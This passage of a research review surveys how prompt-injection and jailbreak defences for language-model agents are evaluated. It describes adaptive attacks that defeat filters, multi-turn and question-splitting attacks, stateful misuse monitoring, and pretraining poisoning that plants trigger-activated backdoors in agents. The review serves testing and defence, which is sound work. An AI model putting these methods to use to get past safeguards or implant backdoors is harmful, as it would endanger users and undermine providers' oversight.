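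MELON also shows how little protection secrecy gives. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On one open model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with a full description of the defence. Cryptographers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs's work in 1883 that the enemy knows the system, and the 19-point difference is a good reason for testers to do the same.

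The fourth family was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants tried to make agents carry out an attacker's task, without knowing which defence, if any, was in place. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of the search, which would probably have done better with several restarts. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

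Attackers may find loopholes in the scoring instead of weaknesses in the defence. In one test, the attacking model learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target likely to echo it, which earned a high score without testing the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks scored as successful by hand, which also guards against judge models' errors.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates may not be comparable across defences, because they tested each defence on its own benchmark with an attack chosen to suit that defence. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios.

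They also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They reason that a defence is not secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day. This assumption is sensible for deciding whether a defence works in principle, but a company also needs to know how many requests an attack takes, because it may notice and block somebody who sends 800 suspicious ones. The tests of filters also gave the search the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker would seldom see.

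### How large is the gap between static and adaptive results?

Several groups measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two small open models, using fixed attacks and then six adaptive ones. For each defence, it recorded the success rate of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

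The two averages come from different sets of test cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on all of them, so they used a "vulnerable subset" of 40 cases selected for each model. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases. With 40 cases, a measured rate of 50% also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because defences with low rates under static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks.

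He et al. attribute the gap to the fact that most of the defences check, in one way or another, whether text resembles a known injection, so an attacker can keep the same goal and change the wording. Their own defence checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. It kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is a better test than most defences have had, but He et al. were testing their own defence, and the limit of the inequality above applies to their result too.

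The choice of fixed attacks can affect measured robustness as much as the switch from fixed to adaptive attacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested web-browsing agents against deceptive pop-ups. On an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the attacker's aim, several defences cut the success rate almost to zero. On the researchers' own fixed pop-ups, which looked harmless, most of the same defences let through at least 87% of attacks. Ten rounds of adaptation then added little in most cases, because the success rates were already so high. The large increases came against defences that had blocked more of the fixed attacks. On agents that also read the page's code, the success rate against SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. On agents that see only screenshots, the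 rate rose from 60.9% to 88.3% against DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, and from 36.9% to 69.8% against a defence that gives the agent worked examples of caution.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their attack pages, which reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks from 87.0% to zero. But on the same type of agent, the retrained detector flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%.

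By late 2026, the standard static tests no longer distinguished between leading models. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that fixed prompt injections stopped working on frontier models around mid-2025. Attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, which the researchers describe as human testing nearing saturation. But that figure comes from reusing attacks that people wrote during the contest, which for a newer model is closer to a static test than to a new contest.

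Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that work in parallel, share notes and see one another's best results. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging somebody's vital signs when the user had asked to book a tutor. This separates the ability to ignore injected instructions from the ability to recognise a dangerous request. Attempts earn partial credit for the right tool and the right details, which again lets the search build on partial successes.

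Even the models that had seemed robust followed injected instructions from the strongest attackers, and every model became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. The success rates do not measure danger to users, because the tests used Gemini without the protections that Google places around it, and a model that performs a harmless action might still refuse a harmful one. However, the results do show that a low success rate for last year's attacker is little evidence that a model will resist this year's.

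### A minimum standard for testing

Adaptive testing used to require an expert willing to spend days or weeks on somebody else's defence. That is now a weaker excuse for skipping it, since *Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents can devise attacks that outperform more than 30 published ones. The paper argues that surviving such automated attacks should be the minimum requirement for any claim of robustness.

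The proposal is reasonable as a minimum standard, but the standard will keep changing because an agent built on a newer model may find an attack that an older one missed. Anyone reporting that a defence passed therefore has to state which attacker it survived and when. The method in *Claudini* also needs gradients, which outsiders cannot obtain from closed models. To test those models, outsiders would need an attacker like Kurakin and colleagues' group of agents, which learns from the target's behaviour alone.

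An automated test also needs a check that the attack works. The simplest check is to run the same search, with the same budget, against the model without its defence. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 100% of cases against undefended Gemini, so a low success rate against a defended version would have been evidence that the defence had an effect. If the search also fails on the undefended model, its failure on the defended one is not evidence about the defence. Partial credit can help with such failures, but only if the score tracks real progress.

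Nasr and colleagues ask the inventors of a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, because they often know its weak points best. They also ask the inventors to release the defence in a form that others can easily attack, and urge companies to give human testers full details of it. This testing can show that a defence is broken, and if the defence survives, that is a reason to take it seriously and keep attacking it.

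Researchers have hardly begun to test some defences against adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at systems that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to detect malicious text. Some designers have attacked their own systems, but most of the headline results still come from static benchmarks, and the field has no standard independent test for these systems. They may well be stronger than filters and defensive prompts, but static benchmarks have already misled researchers about how well those defences work.

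### Benchmarks that last longer

In the Dagstuhl seminar report by Günnemann and colleagues, the working group on benchmarks describes a cycle in which researchers specify a test, attack it, defend against the attack and begin again, with results that soon lose their value. Language models speed up the cycle because they now serve as target, attacker, defence and judge, and anyone can quickly replace one with its successor. A new model may resist an old attack because it is more robust, or because its developer trained it on the benchmark.

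The group first recommends keeping a benchmark's structure fixed and changing its content. In a test with a poisoned email, for example, the names, the task and the attacker's goal could differ each time, so that a model cannot pass by having seen the answers. The group also wants researchers to keep publishing new benchmarks. Scores from two versions of a benchmark are harder to compare because the questions differ, but testers could correct for this by running an older model on both.

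Its second recommendation is to run several versions of each adaptive attack and repeat the runs, because an adaptive search depends on chance at every step. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs of their search.

Repetition is expensive, which is why the group also asks for small representative test sets. In an informal check, its members found that many cases in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together. Such cases add less information than their number suggests. If a benchmark has n cases in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent cases is

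n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 400 cases come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the effective sample size is about 49. A tester could therefore run one or two cases from each group and use the resources saved to run stronger attacks. Developers can overfit to a small set more easily than to a large one, so it is even more important to keep changing the cases in a small set.

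The group's last main recommendation is a shared testing harness, the software that connects a model, a defence and an attack. With it, researchers could test a new attack against every existing defence without rebuilding each experiment. The group also wants testers to measure how much money and time attacks take, but warns against using those measurements to artificially limit a benchmark.

### Do tailored attacks make defences impossible to compare?

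The working group notes a problem with its own advice. If every attack is specific to one defence and one environment, the difference between two success rates may depend more on the attacks than on the defences. Nasr and colleagues' warning about their own numbers seems to confirm this.

Image researchers long ago solved a version of this problem by keeping the attack procedure and its budget fixed. Projected gradient descent produces a different altered picture for every image and every network, but researchers still treat the results as comparable. Ma and colleagues apply this idea to prompt injection. Their benchmark gives a language model a small, fixed number of attempts to improve an injection and tells it only how often each version succeeded. They ran it against ten defences on five models. Zhang and colleagues likewise allow ten rounds for every defence.

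The comparison then holds only for that procedure, budget and target model. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but 28% of their adaptive attacks got through. In the table above, with a larger budget and other models, the rates are 49% and 71%. The order of the defences can also change with the target model. Under the same search, Spotlighting has the lowest attack success rate of the seven defences on GPT-5 Mini and the highest on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

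A fixed procedure may also favour defences that happen to disrupt it. Of the five defences with low attack success rates in static tests, Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, was the only one that Ma and colleagues' attacker could not weaken on GPT-4o-mini. Progent may be much stronger than the others, or it may be vulnerable to a kind of attack that this procedure does not look for. Only a tailored attack can show which explanation is right. Researchers therefore need a common procedure to compare defences and a tailored attack to test whether the best of them holds. Plotting attack success against the number of queries, instead of reporting one rate, would also help, because two defences may eventually fail equally often but take very different numbers of queries to break.

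Getting access to strong attackers is now a bigger obstacle to comparing defences than tailoring the attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, outsiders can reproduce almost none of the adaptive attackers when a new model appears, because most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The one open attacker they could run, Siren, had very low success even on older models. They overstate the shortage somewhat, since Ma and colleagues have published their benchmark and Dhouib and colleagues ran PISmith from its original code. But the benchmark has a deliberately small budget, and PISmith mostly failed to find successful attacks. An outsider who compares defences with public tools may therefore be using a much weaker attacker than the companies have.

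## What does a conversational interface change?

Most of the tests described so far treat an attack as one input followed by one output. In a dialogue, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, and the model's answer depends on the whole conversation. The attacker can also split a task across messages that each look harmless.

### A conversation as a repeated game

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, describe a conversation turn by turn. At turn t the attacker sends a message qₜ, and the model M replies

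rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier messages and replies. The attacker chooses qₜ based on the same history, so the two sides play a repeated game in which each move depends on the ones before. Early turns may only set up a context in which a later request looks ordinary, so the attacker does not need every reply to be harmful.

Testing a model with single messages covers only the first turn, when the conversation has no history. Even a model that answered every possible opening message safely could fail later, because the same message with a different history is a different input.

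Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, work out how little a guarantee for each turn is worth over a whole conversation. Suppose that from any safe point in the conversation, whatever the attacker sends, the model stays safe for one more turn with probability at least p. Then

Pr[ k safe turns in a row ] ≥ pᵏ

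For p = 0.95, this bound guarantees only 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty. A developer who wants a 90% guarantee would have to end every conversation after two turns. Improving the bound requires further assumptions, because it is exact for a model whose turns are independent. Since p refers to the worst possible conversation history, which a single-message test does not examine, passing such a test 95% of the time does not guarantee even 60% over ten turns.

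Liu and colleagues offer a second bound, βᵏ, for models with "safety persistence", where β is the probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. They say this bound is better when β is larger than p, the probability that a turn stays safe. Under their definitions, β cannot be larger than p, because every turn counted in β is also counted in p. Their formal guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, such as five changed characters, and not an attacker who gradually changes the subject.

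### How much does dialogue help the attacker?

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with a single message. Five turns also give the attacker more chances, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of conversation from the effect of trying again. Five independent attempts that each worked 35% of the time would succeed at least once in 88% of cases. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, so repetition alone would probably succeed less often than that.

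*David vs. Goliath* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It trained one model to attack an agent over up to three turns and another to attack it with a single message that could be longer. Their peak success rates on the hardest tasks were similar, at 77.4% and 73.1%, and the single-message attacker ended up using short prompts. This is only one setting, and the three-turn limit means it does not rule out a larger advantage in longer conversations.

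Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. They first ran each attack much as its inventors had, with up to 50 exchanges and its own judge model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with no restarts, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the percentage success rates on GPT-5, now an older model.

| Attack | Original settings | Equal budget, three judges agree |
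|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 18.3 |

The attack with the lowest rate under the original settings came second under the common ones. For the two attacks at the top of the table, the judge mattered more than the budget. Requiring three judges to agree would alone have cut Foot-in-the-Door's rate from 71.1% to 12.0%, while the smaller budget alone would have cut it only to 65.4%.

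The two attacks that held up best, X-Teaming and Crescendo, write each message after reading the model's last reply. The other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang, Wei and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the results, which would fit the idea of a repeated game. But the attacks also differ in other ways, and all the judges were language models.

The largest recent benchmark, *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses fixed scripts, so it does not test this kind of adaptation. It contains 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. On GPT-4.1-mini, its attacks succeeded up to 34.6 percentage points more often than those in the next best dataset. It includes only scripts that had already worked on a panel of models, which partly explains the high success rates. Some topics that seemed harmless in a single message were much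 more effective as attacks over several turns. The benchmark's breadth makes it useful for finding which topics a model handles badly.

To make results comparable, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns and whether the conversation restarts between trials. They should also state whether the attacker sees any hidden signals from the safety system, and whether an attack counts as successful after one harmful reply or only after the attacker completes a harmful task.

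### Stopping a conversation in time

A filter that reads each message separately can miss an attack that builds up slowly. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead computes a safety score after every turn and ends the conversation when the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects n attack conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each. The threshold must be strict enough to stop at least (n + 1) × γ of these conversations before that reply reaches the user. With 199 conversations and γ = 0.95, it must stop at least 190.

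The filter then has, on average, at least a 95% chance of stopping a new attack in time, however good or bad the score is. With a poor score, it also ends many innocent conversations. In the extreme case, it meets the guarantee by ending every conversation before the first reply.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which here means that the new attack comes from the same source as the collected ones. An attacker may adapt within a conversation, as long as the attackers in the collection did so too. But the guarantee no longer holds if people study the filter and invent attacks that the collection does not represent. A developer would therefore need to collect new conversations whenever the population of attackers changed.

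### One channel for instructions and data

When an agent works for a user, the people who wrote the emails, web pages and files it reads also contribute to the conversation. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can accept a customer's name in a field whose contents it never executes. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. A label such as "the following text comes from a web page" only adds more tokens to the sequence.

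Developers cannot solve this by training the model to ignore all instructions in outside text, because users often want it to follow some of them. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent has to take the amount and the recipient from the bill. Whether the agent should act on a sentence depends on both who wrote it and what the user asked for.

The shared channel makes prompt injection a different problem from jailbreaking, although both work through text.

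| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | A third party who can place text where the agent will read it |
| Victim | Whoever the harmful output is later used against | The user |
| Desired behaviour | Refuse the request | Finish the user's task and ignore the attacker's |
| Sign of success | Harmful text, which somebody has to judge | Usually an action, such as a payment or a sent email |

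An injected instruction often contains nothing that a filter for harmful content would recognise. "Forward this message to the address below" is a normal request when it comes from the user. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on web pages with and without planted instructions. Llama Guard 4, a filter for unsafe content, found 23% of the injections in their main test, which used static attacks, and fewer than 1% in a set of deceptive pop-ups. Six commercial general-purpose models, asked to look for injections, found between 92% and 99% in the main test. Like the model it protects, the detecting model takes the attacker's text as input, so the attacker can address instructions to it too.

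### AgentDojo: checking the outcome without a judge

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several results in the previous section, to use the traces that actions leave. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a state, such as the contents of an inbox or an account balance, and tools that let an agent read or change that state.

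Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker task. The workspace setting, for instance, has 40 user tasks and six attacker tasks, which give 240 pairs. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. The attacker's text appears somewhere an outsider could plausibly control, such as an incoming email.

After the agent finishes, one short program checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether it completed the attacker's task. If the attacker's task is "send as much money as possible to this account", for example, the second program checks for the transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection that can take over the agent might also take over the judge.

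The programs measure how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's task succeeds. The second measurement matters because an attacker can do damage just by keeping the agent from completing the user's task. In the original tests in 2024, most models' task completion rates were 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

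A low attack success rate can still be misleading. In those early tests, the more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. One attack told the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal data. The agent often did one but never both, so the attack never succeeded. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this problem, in which testers give the agent the attacker's task as if the user had requested it. If the agent still fails, its failure under attack isn't evidence of security.

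AgentDojo has grown to more than 900 pairs, and its fixed checks make large comparisons practical. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers under identical rules. But Rando and colleagues note that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environment remains a simulation. The fixed checks also suit some attacks better than others. If a hotel's web page leads an agent to recommend that hotel, someone has to judge whether the recommendation was bad.

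A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, makes the agent's work less predictable. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it has longer tasks in areas such as shopping and software development, and some of its outside text contains instructions that help the user. An agent that ignored all instructions in outside text would fail the tasks that depend on them, which makes AgentDyn a fairer test of defences that restrict what an agent may do.

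### Harm in harmless pieces

All of these tests check for a harmful reply or action within one conversation, but some misuse produces neither. OpenAI has described people who used language models at each stage of fraudulent job applications, for tasks such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions. Each request was ordinary, and a model that helped with it was not malfunctioning.

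Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that safety tests should therefore measure what an attacker learns instead of what the model outputs. They imagine an attacker with a weak model of their own who wants the answer to a forbidden question. The weak model breaks the question into innocent-looking parts, puts them to a stronger model with safeguards, and combines the replies. Let p₀ be the weak model's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p₁ its confidence afterwards. The leakage is

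p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and the factor p₁ reduces the result if that confidence is still low. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02.

In one experiment, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, average leakage was 0.95 when the question was split and 0.43 with an established jailbreak method. A safety filter flagged 0.34 messages per attack when the question was split and 1.15 with the jailbreak. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage between the two methods with the same attacking model was small enough to be due to chance.

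### A budget for leakage

Glukhov and colleagues also require a defence to keep the expected leakage over k interactions below a limit ε, for every set of k questions and every attacker whose prior beliefs belong to a stated class. They prove that if each interaction alone leaks at most ε, k interactions leak at most k × ε plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another.

Differential privacy has a similar rule. Two analyses of the same data, each with ε = 1, together satisfy differential privacy with ε = 2, so the owner of a dataset can set a total privacy budget and divide it among analyses. Glukhov and colleagues also compare blocking openly harmful replies to deleting names from records. Data owners once thought deleting names was enough, until researchers identified people by combining the remaining details. Blocking could fail for the same reason, because a user could combine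 the replies that are still allowed.

Glukhov and colleagues give an example of a defence that borrows from the survey technique with coin flips. The system returns the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, where t is the permitted leakage per message divided by the worst possible leakage from any single reply. Suppose the worst reply leaks 0.5, the developer wants to limit total leakage to 0.5 over 100 messages, and the replies are independent. Each message may then leak 0.005, so t is 1%, and the system answers about one message in a hundred. This applies to innocent users too, so the system is nearly useless to them. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that meets their definition must lose some usefulness, because people can use the same facts for good and bad purposes.

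Unlike differential privacy, which protects any record regardless of its contents or what the attacker already knows, a leakage limit requires someone to specify the forbidden knowledge and holds only for attackers whose beliefs fall within a stated class. The rule for adding up leakage also assumes that the k questions are fixed in advance, but the attack in the experiments chose later questions based on earlier answers.

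A privacy budget belongs to the dataset, and every published result uses up part of it, no matter who reads the result. By contrast, a limit of k interactions applies to an attacker, so applying it requires knowing which interactions come from the same person.

### Defences that remember

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) test whether a provider can detect such attacks by following each user over time. They first needed questions that a weak model cannot answer and a strong model refuses, since otherwise the attacker would have no reason to split them up. Of 4,800 generated candidates, only 50 biology questions passed all the filters, along with some on cybersecurity.

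When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Part of the increase is luck, since a refusal counts as wrong while a guess is sometimes right. Brown and colleagues therefore define the attacker's benefit as the gain over the weak model alone, which did little better than random guessing. Splitting helped most against models that refuse often. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% of the questions directly, some jailbreaks did better than splitting.

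A filter that checked one message at a time could barely distinguish the pieces of a harmful question from those of a permitted one, with an AUC of 0.60. Training on examples of the attack raised the AUC to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues then tried a stateful defence, which keeps information about a user between conversations. It scores every message, stores up to 30 of the most suspicious ones for each user, and has a language model read them together. With a larger model reading the messages, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. Because the defence keeps the most suspicious messages instead of the most recent, an attacker cannot displace them by continuing to chat. But false alarms still increased sharply when harmful questions made up a small share of a user's messages.

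An attacker can also switch accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that this takes money and effort and may look unusual. They point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which the attackers split their work across accounts and Anthropic responded partly by banning those accounts. They suggest that providers may want stronger identity or payment checks, but do not study how to design them.

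These measures also reduce the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong. Storing 30 messages is less intrusive than storing a whole history, but the filter selects the ones that look most alarming. For a nurse, those might be questions about overdoses, and for a frightened tenant, questions about weapons. A provider could store only the scores and delete the text, but then the second model could not detect that several questions belong to one task. Identity checks would attach a name to the stored messages, which makes a data breach or a demand from the authorities more serious.

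Because attackers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent users. If a service had a million users, 100 of them malicious, a detector that caught 80% of the malicious users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 80 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If employees reviewed every case, more than 99% of the private conversations they read would belong to innocent users. If the system blocked accounts automatically, nobody would read those conversations, but the same 10,000 innocent people would lose access.

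A provider that keeps no records avoids these problems, but it has to treat each message as if it might be the last piece of a harmful task. In the leakage budget example, that meant leaving 99 of every 100 messages unanswered. Keeping records lets the provider restrict only the users who seem suspicious, but it must monitor every user closely enough to find them.

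## What does scale do to poisoning and robustness?

An attacker can also poison a model's training data before anyone uses the model. In the classical threat model, the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the training set. In one early study of language models, that fraction was 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, this is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If poisoning required a fixed fraction of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because their training sets are larger.

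### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how scale affects poisoning by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

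Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. They measured its effect by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and every model that had seen 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended above 200.

If n documents of t tokens each go into the training set of a model with N parameters, the poisoned fraction is

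n × t / (20 × N)

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned fraction was more than 20 times smaller.

This changes the threat model, because an attacker now needs a certain number of poisoned documents rather than a certain fraction of the training data. Collecting more text does not dilute the attack, and probably brings in more pages that outsiders can edit. Filters also have to be better, because an attacker who places 25,000 poisoned documents still has 250 left after a filter removes 99% of them. Attackers may even be able to poison the fractions assumed in the older threat model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would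 poison about 0.27% of one open pretraining dataset.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers continued training an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But all these backdoors are simple, and the researchers did not test whether the ones from pretraining survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

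The fraction is still the right measure for an attacker who only wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned fraction, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, cutting the fraction to a tenth would cut the damage to about a thirtieth. More clean data therefore does protect a model's general quality, though it may do nothing against a backdoor.

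### What later training erases or brings out

Each training stage after pretraining changes the model's weights again. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but later stages can also strengthen a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using three more stages of training on clean data: example answers, people's preferences between answers, and practice on tasks that software can check.

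One trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and measured the share of prompts on which it issued the command at least once. For the largest model, this share was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% at the end. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands, so a test at that point would have missed most of the problem. The finished agent behaved normally without the trigger and did as well on ordinary tasks as an unpoisoned agent.

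The other trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. With this trigger, the final success rate averaged only 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned documents for this trigger, with one training run per row.

| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Training tokens | Success after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% |
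| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 20.0% |

The 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish had no measurable effect here, and they also failed with the ordinary-text trigger at all three sizes. Issuing a particular command is a more complicated behaviour, and it had to persist through three more stages of training, but the experiments do not show which of these differences raised the number of documents needed. The rows with 50,000 documents do not suggest a constant threshold either, but single runs vary too much to rule one out.

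It is also unclear whether larger models retain more of what they learn from poisoned data. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the final success rate with the ordinary-text trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the reverse for poison that makes a model favour one named entity over another. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger, but neither study tested this.

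Poison can enter at a later stage too. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) attacked models trained to reason step by step. Further fine-tuning on clean data barely lowered the attack's success rate, from 81% to 80%. In another experiment, two rounds of preference training lowered it from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 64% to 51%.

### When clean data makes poison work

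Developers who combine data from many sources can't always rely on testing each source separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which fine-tuning a model on each one alone and looking for bad behaviour fails as a precaution.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with a harmless trait: answering in German when the prompt contains the name Michael. The model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German to 72.0% of prompts with the name and to none without it. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

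Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the trait. Linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the weights, and the trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where the task does not come up. The clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the trait that appears is

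L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is the clean examples' similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and L = 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task.

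The same thing happened with a harmful trait, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating, all with the same special instruction. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before any training. The rate was 15.7% when four fifths of the training set was clean. A small classifier of handwritten digits showed the effect too, so it is not specific to language models, and classical poisoning research could have found it.

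Even if each data source tests clean on its own, the mixture may not be clean. Twenty sources can form more than a million combinations, too many to test. A developer could instead test the final mixture and then leave out one source at a time, which takes 21 training runs. This is feasible when fine-tuning a small model but impractical when pretraining a large one. The tests also have to include the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

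It is still unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves, used two small language models and did not test pretraining. The effect usually required clean data that resembled the poisoned data. School mathematics problems did not strengthen the effect of the cheating examples, while a common set of general instructions did so slightly. With enough poisoned examples, one of the models learned the trait without any clean data.

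### Are larger models harder to fool?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of how model size affects robustness to attacks on a finished model. The researchers mostly turned language models into classifiers, for example of spam or film reviews. Each input then had a single correct label, as in the classical analysis, so those tests did not need a judge model. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), and the main attack was GCG, which uses gradients to swap tokens.

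Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer.

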